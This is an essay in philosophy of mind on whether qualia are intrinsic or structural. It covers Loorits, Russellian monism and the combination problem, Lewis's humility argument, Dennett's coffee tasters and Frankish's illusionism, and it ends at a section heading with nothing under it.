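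Some descriptions of redness as intrinsic leave open whether it is structural. Lewtas, who argues that conscious experience has intrinsic properties that extrinsic ones could not constitute, quotes David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson's remark that perceived redness seems "as intrinsic as squareness". But squareness consists in relations among the parts of a figure. If redness is intrinsic only in that way, it could be a structure inside an experience, as proponents of integrated information theory believe.

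Chalmers argues that someone who thinks phenomenal character is structural cannot simply reject the premise. He accepts that conscious states have structure, both within one complex experience and in the similarities between experiences, but he holds that this is a different kind of structure from the kind in physics. Red and orange are similar in how they look, and someone could know all about the formal structure of a brain without knowing that anything in it felt similar.

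If he is right, a structuralist can accept his whole argument. Phenomenal character could consist entirely of felt similarities and differences that nobody could deduce from physics. The argument would then be a problem for physicalism without supporting intrinsic qualia. To reject the premise, a structuralist must also claim that felt relations are structural in the physicist's sense.

That extra claim is hard to combine with the best answers to Newman's theorem. Structuralists who treat felt similarity as a relation that people know by experiencing it can say which ring of colours is the real one, but they have to explain how that relation fits into physics. Those who reduce similarity to a pure pattern avoid this problem, but any four things can have that pattern. They could try to use physical causes to pick out the right pattern, for example by defining similarity as how easily a brain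 confuses two stimuli. Chalmers would say that this explains the confusion but not the felt resemblance.

### Loorits's solution

Loorits (2014), in *Structural qualia*, treats the difficulty as a conflict among three plausible claims:

- We can fully analyse everything the natural sciences study in terms of structure and relations.
- Consciousness is, or has, something over and above structure and relations.
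- The natural sciences can explain the existence and nature of consciousness.

Any two of these claims rule out the third. Chalmers accepts the first two and concludes that traditional science can't explain consciousness. Loorits rejects the claim that consciousness goes beyond structure. Many who reject it deny that qualities such as redness exist, but he thinks they exist and are complex structures that the mind misperceives as simple.

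Loorits takes his account of the mistake from the biologist Francis Crick and the neuroscientist Christof Koch. They propose that each aspect of experience, such as a colour or a direction of movement, has its own small group of neurons, probably between 100 and 1,000. When the group's activity rises above a threshold, the person becomes conscious of that aspect. Activity also rises slightly in the many groups connected to it, but not enough to make the person conscious of what they represent. Together, these faint activations affect the brain areas that plan behaviour. The person can therefore tell red's network of associations from green's but can't pick out anything within either. Loorits compares this to telling wood from stone when you can't see their molecules.

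Loorits also borrows an example from Daniel Dennett. A low note on a guitar sounds simple at first. After people have listened to its overtones one at a time, they can hear the note as made up of them, and it seems clear that the overtones give the note its guitar-like sound. Loorits expects the same to happen with red if brain stimulation ever reveals its hidden associations, and he would count a quality that could not be broken down this way as evidence against his theory.

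On this view, it makes no sense to suppose that a *zombie*, a physical duplicate of a conscious person without any experience, could exist. A zombie would be like something with the exact molecular structure of wood that wasn't woody. Loorits can also explain why Mary doesn't know what red is like. She knows all about the structure that makes up the experience, but knowing about a structure doesn't produce it in her own brain. This explanation is reasonable, and any structuralist who thinks experiences are brain processes can give it.

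The guitar note example supports less than Loorits needs. It shows that a quality can seem simple and turn out to have parts, which is a reason to distrust introspection about whether qualities are simple. But the overtones that people learn to hear have qualities of their own. Loorits answers that the parts had no qualities until they became conscious. That may be true, but the example can't confirm it, because listeners only find parts that have qualities.

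### Why is there any experience?

Even if phenomenal character is entirely structural, so that its structure explains why an experience is of red and not of green, we can still ask why there is any experience at all. Loorits thinks his theory answers this too. If qualities are patterns of brain activity, then to ask why qualities exist is to ask why those patterns exist, and biologists can hope to answer that. His general principle is that if we can analyse something *fully* in terms of structure, then explaining its structure explains the thing itself. This principle is hard to dispute, so his answer depends on whether qualities can be fully analysed in this way.

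Crick and Koch's theory gives a reason for doubt. The connections that give red its meaning are still in the brain when a person is looking at grass or fast asleep and isn't experiencing red. So the network may explain which quality an experience has, but whether there is an experience depends on whether activity passes the threshold. Loorits can reply that the relevant structure includes the level of activity, but the shape of red's network doesn't help explain why crossing the threshold should feel like anything.

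He could deny that there is any further question once we know what the activity does. Chalmers thinks this denies something obvious and would need exceptionally strong arguments, although he admits that the debate usually comes down to intuition at this point.

Structuralist theories that appeal to relations among qualities have the same gap. A printed table of numbers can list all the distances in human colour space, but no one supposes that the table sees red. The natural reply is that the relations must hold among experiences. This is enough for a theory of what experiences are like, but it assumes that experiences exist.

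Defenders of intrinsic qualia can't claim an advantage here just by saying that red has a feel of its own. Neither that claim nor a list of similarities explains why brains produce feels. Russellian monists claim to have an explanation, because on their view matter already has the intrinsic properties that consciousness consists of, and these properties underlie the structure that physicists describe.

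## Russellian monism and whether intrinsic properties can be known

Russellian monism takes its name from Russell's *The Analysis of Matter*. Alter and Pereboom (2021), in *Russellian Monism and Structuralism About Physics*, reduce the view to three claims:

1. Some of the properties that physicists describe are structural.
2. Underneath these structural properties are *quiddities*, which are not structural.
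3. Consciousness consists of quiddities, perhaps arranged in a particular way.

A quiddity is whatever fills a role that physicists describe. Physicists describe mass by what it does. Bodies with more mass are harder to accelerate and attract other bodies more strongly. The quiddity of mass is the property that makes bodies behave this way. Alter and Pereboom compare it to a ball's roundness, which underlies the ball's tendency to roll downhill. The comparison is imperfect because roundness consists in how the ball's parts are arranged, whereas a quiddity is intrinsic in Pereboom's absolute sense.

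Russellian monism appeals to people because it says what has the structure that physicists describe and gives consciousness a place in nature. It also lets experiences have effects without breaking any law of physics, since the quiddity of mass has whatever effects mass has. Chalmers (2013), in *Panpsychism and Panprotopsychism*, presents one version as a synthesis of materialism and dualism that keeps the main premises of the arguments for both.

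Structuralists about phenomenal character can accept quiddities as the basis of matter. They could even agree that experiences consist of quiddities, as long as only the relations among them affect what the experiences are like. Russellian monists usually think that the quiddities themselves also affect this. If they are right, two brains with exactly the same structure could have different experiences because different quiddities fill the same roles.

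### What quiddities might be like

On the panpsychist version, quiddities are *phenomenal*, so there is something it is like for an electron to have them, though presumably something very simple. On the other main version, they are only *protophenomenal*, which means there is nothing it is like to have one, but many of them together can make up an experience. In *The Combination Problem for Panpsychism*, Chalmers adds two conditions so that ordinary materialism doesn't count as a protophenomenal view. Protophenomenal properties must be distinct from the structural properties in physics, and truths about them must entail the truths about experience by reasoning alone.

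The protophenomenal version doesn't require electrons to have experiences, but it has to explain how things without experience combine to produce something that has it. Chalmers doesn't think this is obviously impossible, because he traces the gap between physics and consciousness to physical truths being structural, and protophenomenal truths are not structural.

*Panqualityism*, a variant of Russellian monism that Herbert Feigl named in 1958, holds that quiddities are qualities like redness, which exist even when no one is aware of them. An experience of red occurs when something becomes aware of the quality. Sam Coleman, who currently defends the view, explains this awareness by the role the quality plays in a larger system. Chalmers objects that we can imagine any such role being filled without awareness. Many Russellian monists reject purely functional theories of experience for the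 same reason.

Some Russellian monists call themselves physicalists. Alter and Coleman, in *Russellian Physicalism and Protophenomenal Properties*, call the hidden properties "inscrutables". On the physicalist version, these count as physical even though physicists describe only what they do. Russellian physicalists can then explain that zombies seem possible because people who imagine them copy the structure and forget the inscrutables. This explanation assumes, without proof, that anyone who understood the inscrutables would see why they have to produce experience.

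### Does physics have to be purely structural?

Many accounts of Russellian monism include the claim that physics describes only structure and dynamics. Alter and Pereboom think the view doesn't need this claim. If physicists one day described the quiddity of mass directly, using a concept that goes beyond mathematics, space, time and laws, physics would not be purely structural. Quiddities could still underlie structure and make up consciousness.

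Alter and Pereboom use this to answer the philosopher Alyssa Ney, who argues that physicists describe mass by more than its effects, because they also say what kind of mathematics represents it. Mass is represented by a single positive number, for instance, while other properties need a different representation. Ney concludes that the limits of physics give us no good reason to add quiddities. Alter and Pereboom reply that a mathematical description is still structural, even if it isn't about relations between bodies. They add that if Ney has found something non-structural in physics, Russellian monists can accept it.

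That is a good defence of the view's consistency, but it gives up one reason for believing the view. If physicists described everything about matter, including its intrinsic properties, and found nothing that could make up an experience, Russellian monism would be false. The view avoids this refutation only as long as part of matter's nature remains unknown or turns out to be what the monists expect.

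### A few basic qualities and many experiences

Even if electrons and quarks have qualities, Russellian monists still have to explain how those qualities produce the taste of mint or the look of a ripe tomato. This is part of the *combination problem*. William James gave the classic statement in the 1890s with the example of twelve men who each think of one word of a sentence. However close together they stand, nobody is conscious of the whole sentence. James was concerned with how separate minds could combine into one, but Chalmers argues that similar problems arise for qualities and for structure.

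Chalmers calls the main difficulty about qualities the *palette problem*. Physics has only a handful of fundamental properties, so there should be only a handful of quiddities. It is hard to see how so few basic qualities could produce the vast range of colours, sounds, smells and tastes that humans experience.

Mixing a few basic qualities, as painters mix a few colours to get many, yields only limited variety. Suppose there are three basic qualities, and that what an experience is like depends only on their proportions. The proportions add up to one, so any two determine the third, and every possible experience has a place on a flat triangle. The triangle has two dimensions, but colour alone needs three. If overall intensity also counts, there are three dimensions, which is enough for colour but leaves none for smell or sound.

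The proportions of quiddities also can't explain much of the difference between experiences. When someone turns from a tomato to a lettuce, nearly all the particles in their brain stay the same, with the same masses and charges. If each fundamental property has one quiddity, the mixture of quiddities hardly changes, although the experience goes from red to green. The difference must then come mostly from how the quiddities are arranged.

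This brings Russellian monism closer to structuralism than its supporters might like, because arrangement would explain why one experience is of red and another of green. The two views still differ, because the arrangement is of parts inside the brain rather than of colours relative to one another, and Russellian monists can say that different quiddities in the same arrangement would feel different.

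Russellian monists who appeal to arrangement also need to explain how it could produce a new quality. Chalmers points out that an object that is somewhat red and somewhat white in the same place is pink. But a red object beside a white one doesn't make anything pink. Quiddities belong to separate particles, so they are like the colors of the two objects. Some panpsychists suggest that a special relation joins the particles' experiences, perhaps the relation between two things a person experiences together, such as a sight and a sound. But this would only bring the basic qualities into one experience, not turn them into redness.

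Chalmers divides the solutions into two classes. *Small-palette* solutions keep the few basic qualities and look for a better account of how they combine. Roelofs, for example, suggests that processes in the brain "confuse" the basic qualities with one another, so that people experience a blend instead of the ingredients. Chalmers replies that we can imagine the same ingredients and processes without any blend. *Large-palette* solutions put the whole range of colours, sounds and smells at the fundamental level, which removes most of the need for combination. But physics has too few roles for so many qualities, so the extra ones would have no effects unless several qualities can fill the same role. In that case the world would be much more complicated than the simple laws of physics indicate.

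Chalmers thinks the palette problem is inconclusive, since a few qualities of the right sort might be very flexible. He takes a problem about structure more seriously. The quiddity of mass has to come in degrees, because mass does, and in general quiddities should have the same structure as the physical properties they underlie. Anything they make up should then have the structure of something physical, such as the brain. But the visual field's structure is not much like the brain's. Someone looking at a plain red wall experiences an even expanse of red, while the underlying brain activity is spread across many separate cells.

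Chalmers thinks the best reply is that experience matches the information in the brain, not its physical layout. A folded sheet of paper and a pattern of magnetic spots on a disk can contain the same map of a city. But the quiddities underlie masses and charges, and it is unclear why they should combine in a way that follows the information. Structuralists can identify what an experience is like with the informational pattern itself, so they don't have this difficulty.

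Mendelovici, in *Panpsychism's combination problem is a problem for everyone*, answers that other theories of mind face similar puzzles, such as how separate experiences form a unified one and how new quality spaces arise from old ones. She suggests that people don't know certain key facts about how mental things combine, so panpsychists need not be embarrassed that they can't explain it. This is a fair defence, but the reason for preferring panpsychism was that it would make the origin of experience intelligible. *Combination for Panpsychists* argues that if combination is left unexplained, the view loses its advantage over ordinary physicalism, even if panpsychists find their own gap less daunting.

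### Lewis's argument for humility

David Lewis argued in *Ramseyan Humility*, published posthumously in 2009, that if there are quiddities, nobody can find out which ones there are. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Humility Regarding Intrinsic Properties* defines "humility" as the claim that human beings, and anyone who learns about the world as they do, can never know certain intrinsic properties of material things.

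Lewis imagines that physicists have a true and complete theory of everything fundamental. They introduced words such as "mass" and "charge" to state it, so these words refer to whatever properties fill the roles the theory describes. The theory and its Ramsey sentence, which says only that *some* properties fill the roles, have the same consequences for everything we can state without those words, including all experimental results. So if different sets of properties could fill the roles, we could not learn from any experiment which set does.

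Lewis gives two arguments that different sets of properties could fill the same theoretical roles. In a miniature theory, things with one property attract each other and things with another repel each other. Suppose F in fact makes things attract and G makes them repel.

| Possible world | What makes things attract | What makes things repel |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | F | G |
| After a swap | G | F |
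| After a replacement | H | G |

In the *permutation argument*, Lewis holds that we can freely recombine the basic ingredients of the world to get other possible worlds, and that the laws of nature could have been different. So there is a possible world in which the properties F and G have traded places, both in where they occur and in the laws about them. Things there attract and repel exactly as they do here. The two properties must be of the same general kind, since a property that comes in degrees could not take the place of one that doesn't.

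Even if the permutation argument succeeds, we could know that F and G fill the two roles and be ignorant only of which fills which. The argument also doesn't apply to a property that is the only one of its kind. The *replacement argument* covers both cases. Lewis thinks that there could be fundamental properties which do nothing in the actual world, or which exist only in other possible worlds. If H is one of them, there is a possible world in which H fills F's role. Nothing that anyone could observe would be different, so nobody can know that F rather than H fills that role in the actual world.

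Readers disagree about what Lewis concluded. Schwarz, in *Lewis's argument for Humility*, remarks that Lewis never quite states the thesis, and takes its core to be that our evidence can't rule out worlds that differ from ours only by a swap of fundamental properties. In one sense we obviously know that mass is the property that makes things resist acceleration. Ann Whittle relies on a lenient standard like this to reject humility. *A partial defense of Ramseyan humility* replies that Lewis's stricter standard is legitimate too. We can refer to something without being able to identify it, as with Fred the burglar.

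Is this just ordinary scepticism? I can't rule out by observation that I am dreaming, but most people think I can still know I'm awake. According to *Three Arguments For Humility*, Lewis does look like a sceptic who assumes that knowledge of the world requires evidence, though he also relies on principles about the meanings of words. Those principles make his case harder to dismiss. I know what dreaming is, and can believe that I'm not doing it. But if "mass" only means "whatever fills the mass role", then people can't even express the belief that F fills it and H doesn't. The letters in the table don't help, because they don't tell us what F and H are like.

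### Is there anything to be ignorant of?

Lewis's argument depends on the table describing three different worlds. Sydney Shoemaker and others have held that what a property does is essential to it. On this view, a property that makes things attract could not have made them repel, so the swapped world is the actual world with the labels exchanged. There would then be no fact we fail to know. Structuralists respond to inverted colours in the same way, saying that the inversion is one case described twice.

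*Ontic structural realists* go further and say that reality, at least as science describes it, is wholly structural. This view, as usually understood, implies that there are no quiddities, so it is incompatible with Russellian monism, as Alter and Pereboom point out.

Properties with matching roles are a problem for anyone who identifies properties by what they do. Eric Hiddleston, whom Alter and Pereboom discuss, thinks it surely possible for two distinct properties to have perfectly symmetrical roles. Electric charge is nearly an example. The force between two charges depends on their product, so reversing the sign of every charge in the universe would leave every electrical force unchanged. Some radioactive decays would differ, much as the lightness of yellow would reveal an inverted spectrum. But in a universe with only electrical forces, positive and negative charge would have the same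 role and still be two properties, like two corners of an equilateral triangle.

Some philosophers prefer a purely structural world because it would contain nothing unknowable. *Structural Humility* (2021) undercuts this motive. It considers humility about individual things as well as about their intrinsic properties. For instance, if two exactly similar electrons had changed places throughout history, nobody could tell. Lewis thought that exchanging properties would produce a different world, but that exchanging individuals in this way would not. The paper argues that we should accept a similar ignorance about the structure of space-time, whatever we think space-time is. If so, a world without quiddities would still contain something unknowable.

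### Are people acquainted with any quiddities?

Lewis recognised a possible exception to humility. If all the fundamental properties in the actual world are qualia, and if revelation (Lewis's Identification Thesis) is true, then someone could know a fundamental property for what it is, and not merely as whatever fills a certain role. Majeed (2016) examines this exception in detail in *Ramseyan humility*.

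Neither assumption is enough by itself. If electrons have qualia but having a quale doesn't reveal its nature, the quiddities stay unknown. If people know their own qualia but these are not fundamental, what they know is not a quiddity. Lewis rejected revelation, so he had no reason to make the exception himself.

Lewis denied that we know which property fills which role, and even the two assumptions together may not give us that knowledge. I could know exactly what a certain quality is like, and know that something fills the role of mass, without knowing that this quality fills it. Similarly, I could know Fred well and know that there is a burglar without knowing that Fred is the burglar. A Russellian panpsychist would need a theory that connects particular qualities with particular roles, and physics doesn't provide one.

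Another problem is that, on most versions of the view, redness consists of a huge number of quiddities, which nobody notices. Critics use this against panpsychists who rely on introspection, arguing that if introspection reveals the nature of consciousness, it should reveal these ingredients. Chalmers answers that introspection may reveal the nature of redness but not what a particular instance of redness is made of, just as one can know what a chair is without knowing whether this one is oak or pine. Roelofs (2020), in *Consciousness, Revelation, and Confusion*, looks for a form of revelation strong enough to refute physicalism but not strong enough to refute panpsychism.

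If Chalmers's answer is right, humility and acquaintance are compatible, because people could know redness while remaining ignorant of every quiddity. But acquaintance with redness would then not support the claim that its ingredients are themselves phenomenal, since someone could have exactly the same acquaintance if the ingredients were protophenomenal, or ordinary physical properties with no hidden intrinsic nature.

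Chalmers contrasts redness, which seems knowable, with the quiddities of matter, which don't. Panpsychists therefore have to explain why a property that is hidden in an electron should be knowable in a person. The usual explanation is that people know matter only through its effects on their senses, except for the matter of their own brain. This is coherent, but it means that everything anyone believes about the inner nature of the rest of the universe is extrapolated from their own brain, which is an unusual piece of matter.

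Structuralists can use Lewis's reasoning to challenge the contrast. If red and green have natures of their own, an inverted spectrum exchanges them just as the permutation argument exchanges F and G. So if that argument shows that nobody knows which quiddity fills the role of mass, a parallel argument seems to show that nobody knows which quality fills the place of red. Since hardly anyone believes that, structuralists conclude that red and green have no such natures to exchange, just as Shoemaker would say about mass.

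Defenders of intrinsic qualia reply that Lewis's argument is about evidence that reaches people through effects. If having an experience is itself the evidence, then a person whose experiences of red and green were swapped would have different evidence, even if they said the same things about it. This is a good reply to the argument from humility, and it relies entirely on acquaintance. But that person would insist that they know exactly what red is like, in the same words and for the same physical reasons as a counterpart whose experiences were not swapped. The awkward consequence is that, if both are right, what they know makes no difference to anything they say.

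## What is left if there are no intrinsic qualia: structuralism or eliminativism

If swapping someone's red and green would change nothing they say or do, perhaps there is nothing to swap. Manzotti and Perconti (2026) develop this suspicion into a dilemma in *Quining qualia again*. If an intrinsic quality affects what people report and remember, it is one of the causes that scientists study, and its defenders have to explain what it adds to the others. If it has no such effects, it can't explain why anyone reports having it. Manzotti and Perconti admit that this doesn't prove that intrinsic qualities don't exist, and they accept that people have experiences that differ in quality.

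Structuralists and eliminativists both reject intrinsic qualia. Structuralists keep phenomenal character, while eliminativists think that nothing deserving that name remains without intrinsic qualities. The best-known argument for eliminativism uses a story about coffee.

### Dennett's coffee tasters

The title of *Quining Qualia* (Dennett 1988) uses a joke verb, formed from the name of the philosopher W. V. Quine, that means denying the existence of something real. Dennett accepts that conscious experience is real and has properties, but denies that these properties are special in the ways philosophers have supposed. On the traditional view, as he describes it, qualia are intrinsic and ineffable, meaning that nobody can fully put them into words. They are also private, meaning that nobody can compare theirs with anyone else's, and people are directly aware of their own.

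Dennett imagines two tasters, Chase and Sanborn, whose job is to keep the taste of Maxwell House coffee constant. Both loved the coffee when they started, but about six years later neither likes it. Chase says the coffee tastes the same as ever, but he has become a more sophisticated drinker. Sanborn says his standards are the same, but his taste buds have gone wrong and the coffee now tastes different to him.

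Either man could be wrong. The taste may have drifted too slowly for Chase to notice. Sanborn may misremember the old taste, just as adults who return to their first classroom find the desks smaller than they remember. It may also be that each man's taste and memory have both changed a little.

Tests would help, but they can only detect large differences. If Chase can't recognise a coffee in a blind tasting a few minutes after first trying it, we have little reason to trust his claim about the past six years. Physiologists might find damage early in the pathway from Sanborn's taste buds. The tasters' own opinions are worse evidence than the tests, because a taster's judgement depends both on how the coffee tastes and on how he reacts to the taste, and he can't separate the two just by attending to them. So Chase isn't directly aware of whether the taste has stayed the same.

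Chase could avoid this problem by no longer separating the taste from his reaction to it. His wife tells him that adding the dislike changes the experience. An experienced beer drinker might similarly say that the taste people learn to like isn't the taste of their first sip. But then a taste depends partly on the drinker's reactions, so it isn't intrinsic. Defenders of qualia therefore seem to have to choose between tastes that are intrinsic and tastes that people can't be wrong about.

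This is a good argument against anyone who thinks people can't be mistaken about whether their qualia have changed, but Dennett knows of nobody who still defends that view. Defenders of revelation need only claim that people know the quality of the experience they are having now. Chase could know exactly what today's coffee tastes like and misremember what it tasted like six years ago. Dennett asks what the point is of claiming such knowledge if nothing follows from it, not even whether the taste has changed. That is a fair question about how useful the knowledge is, but people can know something real even if the knowledge is useless.

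Dennett also complains that there is no accepted definition of "intrinsic", and cites Lewis's failure to find one. This complaint is weaker now, because Langton and Lewis proposed a definition ten years later, although philosophers still disagree about the details. Dennett adds that intrinsic qualities seem to be "atomic and unanalyzable". But having longer legs than arms is an intrinsic property that consists in a relation among parts, so intrinsic properties need not be either.

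If the beer drinker is right, tastes are relational, but the relations are to the drinker's reactions rather than to other tastes. So eliminating intrinsic tastes in this way wouldn't establish structuralism.

### A structuralist's answer to Chase and Sanborn

Structuralists can do better than the tasters' memories, because they can compare old similarity ratings with new ones. Suppose that when Chase and Sanborn joined the company, each rated how different Maxwell House tasted from three other drinks, on a scale from 0 to 7. Both gave 3 for a darker roast, 5 for tea and 6 for cocoa. Six years later Chase gives the same numbers, and Sanborn gives 5, 2 and 6. If a taste is a place among other tastes, these ratings support both men's stories. The coffee has kept its place for Chase and moved for Sanborn. (The tastes of the dark roast and the tea may have moved instead, but for a structuralist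 only the relative change matters.)

Chase and his wife can still disagree about whether pleasantness is part of a taste. If pleasantness is one of the respects in which tastes resemble each other, the coffee is now more like other things that Chase dislikes, so its taste has changed. If we leave pleasantness out, the taste is the same. Structuralists can say that each answer is correct about a different set of relations, but they have to decide which set they mean by "taste".

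In another of Dennett's cases, surgeons rewire Chase's taste buds so that sugar tastes salty, salt tastes sour, and so on. He adapts so well that he passes every test just as he did before. Either the tastes have returned to normal, or they are still wrong and his memories have changed to match. Dennett thinks neither Chase nor the physiologists could tell which.

A structuralist can say that the tastes are back to normal, provided the space of tastes is irregular enough that any taste still wrong would show up in Chase's similarity ratings. This assumes that the ratings reflect how the foods taste. Dennett could reply that Chase may have learned new habits of rating as well as new memories, and the structuralist can't rule this out from the ratings alone.

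Dennett describes a real patient with brain damage who couldn't name the colours he saw but could match and sort them without error, and who was unaware of any problem. Dennett thinks our ordinary idea of qualia doesn't settle whether this man's colour experience was normal. For a structuralist, the sorting is good evidence that his experience was normal and that his difficulty was with words.

But some cases are hard for structuralists. A woman with brain damage said that colours looked "drained out", and Dennett imagines a patient who makes the same complaint but passes every colour test. Perhaps all this patient's colours have changed relative to the ones she remembers, or perhaps she is mistaken. We can't find out which by testing how she compares her present colours with one another.

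### Do people notice their experiences at all?

Dennett's tasters assume that how the coffee tastes is a feature of their experience. In "The Intrinsic Quality of Experience" (1990), Gilbert Harman denied that people are ever aware of the intrinsic features of their experiences. If you look at a tree and try to attend to such a feature, he argued, you will find only features of the tree, such as the green of its leaves. People looking at a painting of a unicorn can attend to the paint as well as the unicorn, but Harman thought they can't attend to the "mental paint" of their experiences in the same way.

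Manzotti and Perconti likewise say that yellow belongs to the banana and that nobody needs an inner copy of it. An inner copy would also need someone to see it, and we would then have to explain how that inner observer sees. They admit that this argument is less effective against people who think a quality is conscious without anyone having to observe it.

Harman's observation is plausible for colours in good light, but it fits some other experiences less well. When short-sighted people take off their glasses, a tree looks blurred, but it doesn't seem to have become fuzzy itself. Harman's defenders can reply that the experience gives less definite information about where the tree's edges are. Even if they are right about blur, Harman's claim removes only one source of evidence for intrinsic qualia. Experiences might still have intrinsic qualities that nobody can notice, though people who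 believe in qualia because of introspection couldn't appeal to these.

His claim also affects structuralists. If the redness seems to be on the tomato, the similarity between red and orange presumably seems to hold between the tomato and an orange, not between two experiences. Structuralists can accept this and say that what it is like to see orange depends on relations among the colours that things appear to have. But they can't assume that people simply detect these relations in the objects, because the physics of light alone doesn't explain why hues form a ring.

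### Two meanings of "phenomenal character"

Whether structuralists are eliminativists depends partly on what "phenomenal character" means. If it means an intrinsic quality, then denying intrinsic qualia means denying phenomenal character, and structuralism is a form of eliminativism. If it means what an experience is like, it remains open whether this consists of intrinsic qualities, relations or something else.

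The word "qualia" has a similar history. Balconi, Cardella and colleagues (2026) observe in *The end of qualia* that the debate about qualia helped to establish that a science of consciousness must address experience. Qualia also became the basis of a challenge to physicalism. Someone can accept qualia as what needs explaining without accepting that they are intrinsic or non-physical.

Dennett thinks the choice between eliminating qualia and explaining them in other terms is often a matter of tactics. Biologists could have used *élan vital*, the old name for a supposed life force, as a name for DNA. He thinks this would have been foolish because the name would have brought the old confusions with it. He also has his own version of the question whether your blue is the same as mine, namely whether we can tell apart roughly the same things over a wide range of conditions, which experimenters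 can find out.

This is very close to what structuralists measure. If Dennett is right that the difference is tactical, he and the structuralists agree about the facts and differ only about whether to keep the word "qualia". But most structuralists think patterns of discrimination explain what experiences are like, and that what experiences are like is something over and above patterns in what people say and do. They need a notion of "what it is like" that is weaker than the traditional one but still means something.

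### Frankish's argument against a middle position

Keith Frankish argued in a 2007 blog post, *Qualia: The real thing*, that there is no such notion. He developed the argument in *Quining diet qualia* (2012), where he distinguishes three kinds of qualia by analogy with soft drinks:

- *Classic qualia* are qualities of experience that people can introspect and that are intrinsic, ineffable and subjective.
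- *Diet qualia* are simply the feel of experiences, or what they are like, without any claim that this is intrinsic, ineffable or subjective.
- *Zero qualia* are whatever properties of experiences dispose people to judge that they have classic qualia.

Many physicalists reject classic qualia but say everyone can agree that diet qualia exist and need explaining. Frankish thinks the diet notion has no content of its own. Once we stop thinking of the redness of an experience as intrinsic, ineffable and subjective, he finds nothing left except the person's tendency to judge that the experience has such a quality. He suspects that anyone who insists a feel is left over is thinking of classic qualia again. He concludes that people who reject classic qualia should accept that only zero qualia need explaining.

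This is the basis of *illusionism*, the view that phenomenal consciousness doesn't exist but only seems to. Illusionists can agree that people see, feel pain and talk about their experiences. They deny that these states have phenomenal properties, and try to explain why people believe they do.

Dennett had used a similar argument against Sydney Shoemaker, who defined qualia as the qualitative or phenomenal features that make experiences resemble and differ from one another. Dennett asked what "qualitative or phenomenal" meant. Shoemaker excluded features of the brain because people can't introspect them. But Dennett can introspect that some of his visual states are alike in making him think about going to bed, and nobody would call that likeness a quale. So resemblance between experiences can't identify qualia unless we already know which resemblances count.

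In *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage*, Eric Schwitzgebel replies to Frankish with a definition of phenomenal consciousness by example. It is the obvious feature that seeing colours, feeling pain and having vivid dreams share, and that the release of growth hormone lacks. This definition doesn't mention intrinsic or ineffable qualities, so structuralists can use it and then offer relations as a theory of what it picks out. An illusionist can answer that the obvious feature might be only a tendency to judge that something special is going on. But that would also be a theory of what the examples share, and the definition doesn't presuppose that it is wrong.

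Pete Mandik (2016), in *Meta-Illusionism and Qualia Quietism*, doubts both sides because philosophers define "qualia", "phenomenal property" and "what-it's-like-ness" in terms of one another, and he is sceptical of the problems they state using these words. Structuralists can partly answer him, since the people who rated 93 colours understood the question "how different do these look?" without learning any of this vocabulary. But the ratings alone don't show that "look" refers to anything phenomenal.

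### Is felt similarity enough?

Frankish's argument seems to apply to structuralists, since they give up intrinsic qualities but still talk about what it is like to see red. However, they can keep some of what he removes. They can say that experiences are subjective, in the sense that only the person who has them is aware of them from the inside, and that people may never be able to describe them fully. They can also say that *felt similarity*, such as the likeness people notice between a red chip and an orange one, is left when the intrinsic qualities are gone.

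Frankish could ask about felt similarity, as he did about redness, whether it is just a disposition to judge that two chips are alike or something more. If it is something more, it is hard to see how it differs from a classic quale of likeness.

The structuralist can accept the second option. A felt likeness between two chips is a relation, so it isn't an intrinsic quality of either colour, even if it is an intrinsic feature of the whole experience. But felt similarity is then just as mysterious as redness was. Anyone who adopted structuralism to make consciousness easier to explain has moved the difficulty from the colours to the relations between them.

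The first option makes similarity easy to explain, but it may leave out the feeling. Dennett imagines a machine that analyses wine chemically and prints a review, and he thinks it might outperform human tasters. The machine could also rate how alike two wines are, and its ratings might match a person's exactly. If felt similarity is only a disposition to give such ratings, the machine has it too. Most people would say the machine feels nothing, and a structuralist who agrees must name a further difference between the machine and the person.

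One possible difference is Frankish's zero qualia, which dispose people to judge that their experiences have intrinsic, ineffable and subjective qualities. A machine that only rates wines makes no such judgements, so sorting things by similarity isn't enough even for zero qualia. Structuralists who stop at discrimination therefore have to explain why people think that red has a simple quality of its own. Austen Clark calls this an illusion, but he thinks that people's experience does have phenomenal character and that they are wrong only about its nature. Philosophers often call this milder view *weak illusionism*.

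### Where current theories stand

In *Illusionism's discontent*, Katalin Balog says that Frankish presents illusionism as the least unattractive of three flawed options. The other two are *radical realism* and *conservative realism*. Radical realists, such as dualists, think that the world contains more than physical things, while conservative realists think that consciousness is real but entirely physical. Structuralists could belong to any of the three groups, depending on what they say about similarity. Those who take felt similarity as basic and deny that it follows from physical facts are radical realists. Those who think it is a physical relation in the brain are conservative realists, and those who think there are only dispositions to sort and judge are close to illusionism.

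Lyre, like Loorits, is a conservative realist. He rejects the traditional notion of qualia but calls his view physicalist and reductionist. His theory is about what makes one conscious state differ from another, not what makes a state conscious, so he has no direct answer to Frankish, who asks what there is to being phenomenal at all. Lyre also claims that structures in the brain mirror the structure of experience. If two colours felt very similar while the relevant brain states were far apart, that would count against this claim, but he could still hold that experiences are relational. He would need to give that up only if there were a convincing case of two qualities with the same relations but different feels, like the glow and the hum.

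Rosenthal is harder to place because he separates qualities from consciousness. He thinks a mental quality can occur unconsciously, for example when someone reacts to a colour without noticing it, and that it becomes conscious when the person has a thought about being in that state. What it is like to see red then depends on how the person is aware of their own state. This gives him an account of both the quality and the feel without intrinsic qualia, although critics will say that adding a thought to an unfelt state doesn't explain why it feels like anything. His view depends on experiments more than most do, and would lose much of its support if careful tests showed that people never discriminate between stimuli they are unaware of.

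Hendren and colleagues reject the choice between intrinsic quality and relations. They keep the intrinsic and subjective parts of the classic notion but deny that any quality is simple. Frankish's argument doesn't apply to them in its usual form, because they don't weaken the notion enough to be left with diet qualia. They propose to test whether the inner structures their theory assigns to colours reproduce the similarities people report. A mismatch would count against their account of colour.

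Illusionists have to explain, without appealing to phenomenal properties, why people are so sure that they have them. If every good explanation of these beliefs had to mention how experiences really feel, illusionism would be false. But a successful illusionist explanation would not persuade someone who thinks that phenomenal properties have no effects, because they already expect people's beliefs about these properties to have a purely physical explanation.

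Shabasson (2024) argues for illusionism in *Having Experience and Knowing Experience*. He thinks that realists divide phenomenal consciousness into an experience and the person's knowledge of what it is like, and that all four realist accounts he examines are incoherent. Structuralists who rely on felt similarity also have to explain how someone knows that two chips feel alike. If the likeness and the judgement of it are separate, the judgement could be wrong, and Chase's problem returns even within a single glance. If they are the same, it is hard to say what the structuralist believes in that an illusionist denies.

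## Brain recordings and theories that match neural to phenomenal structure

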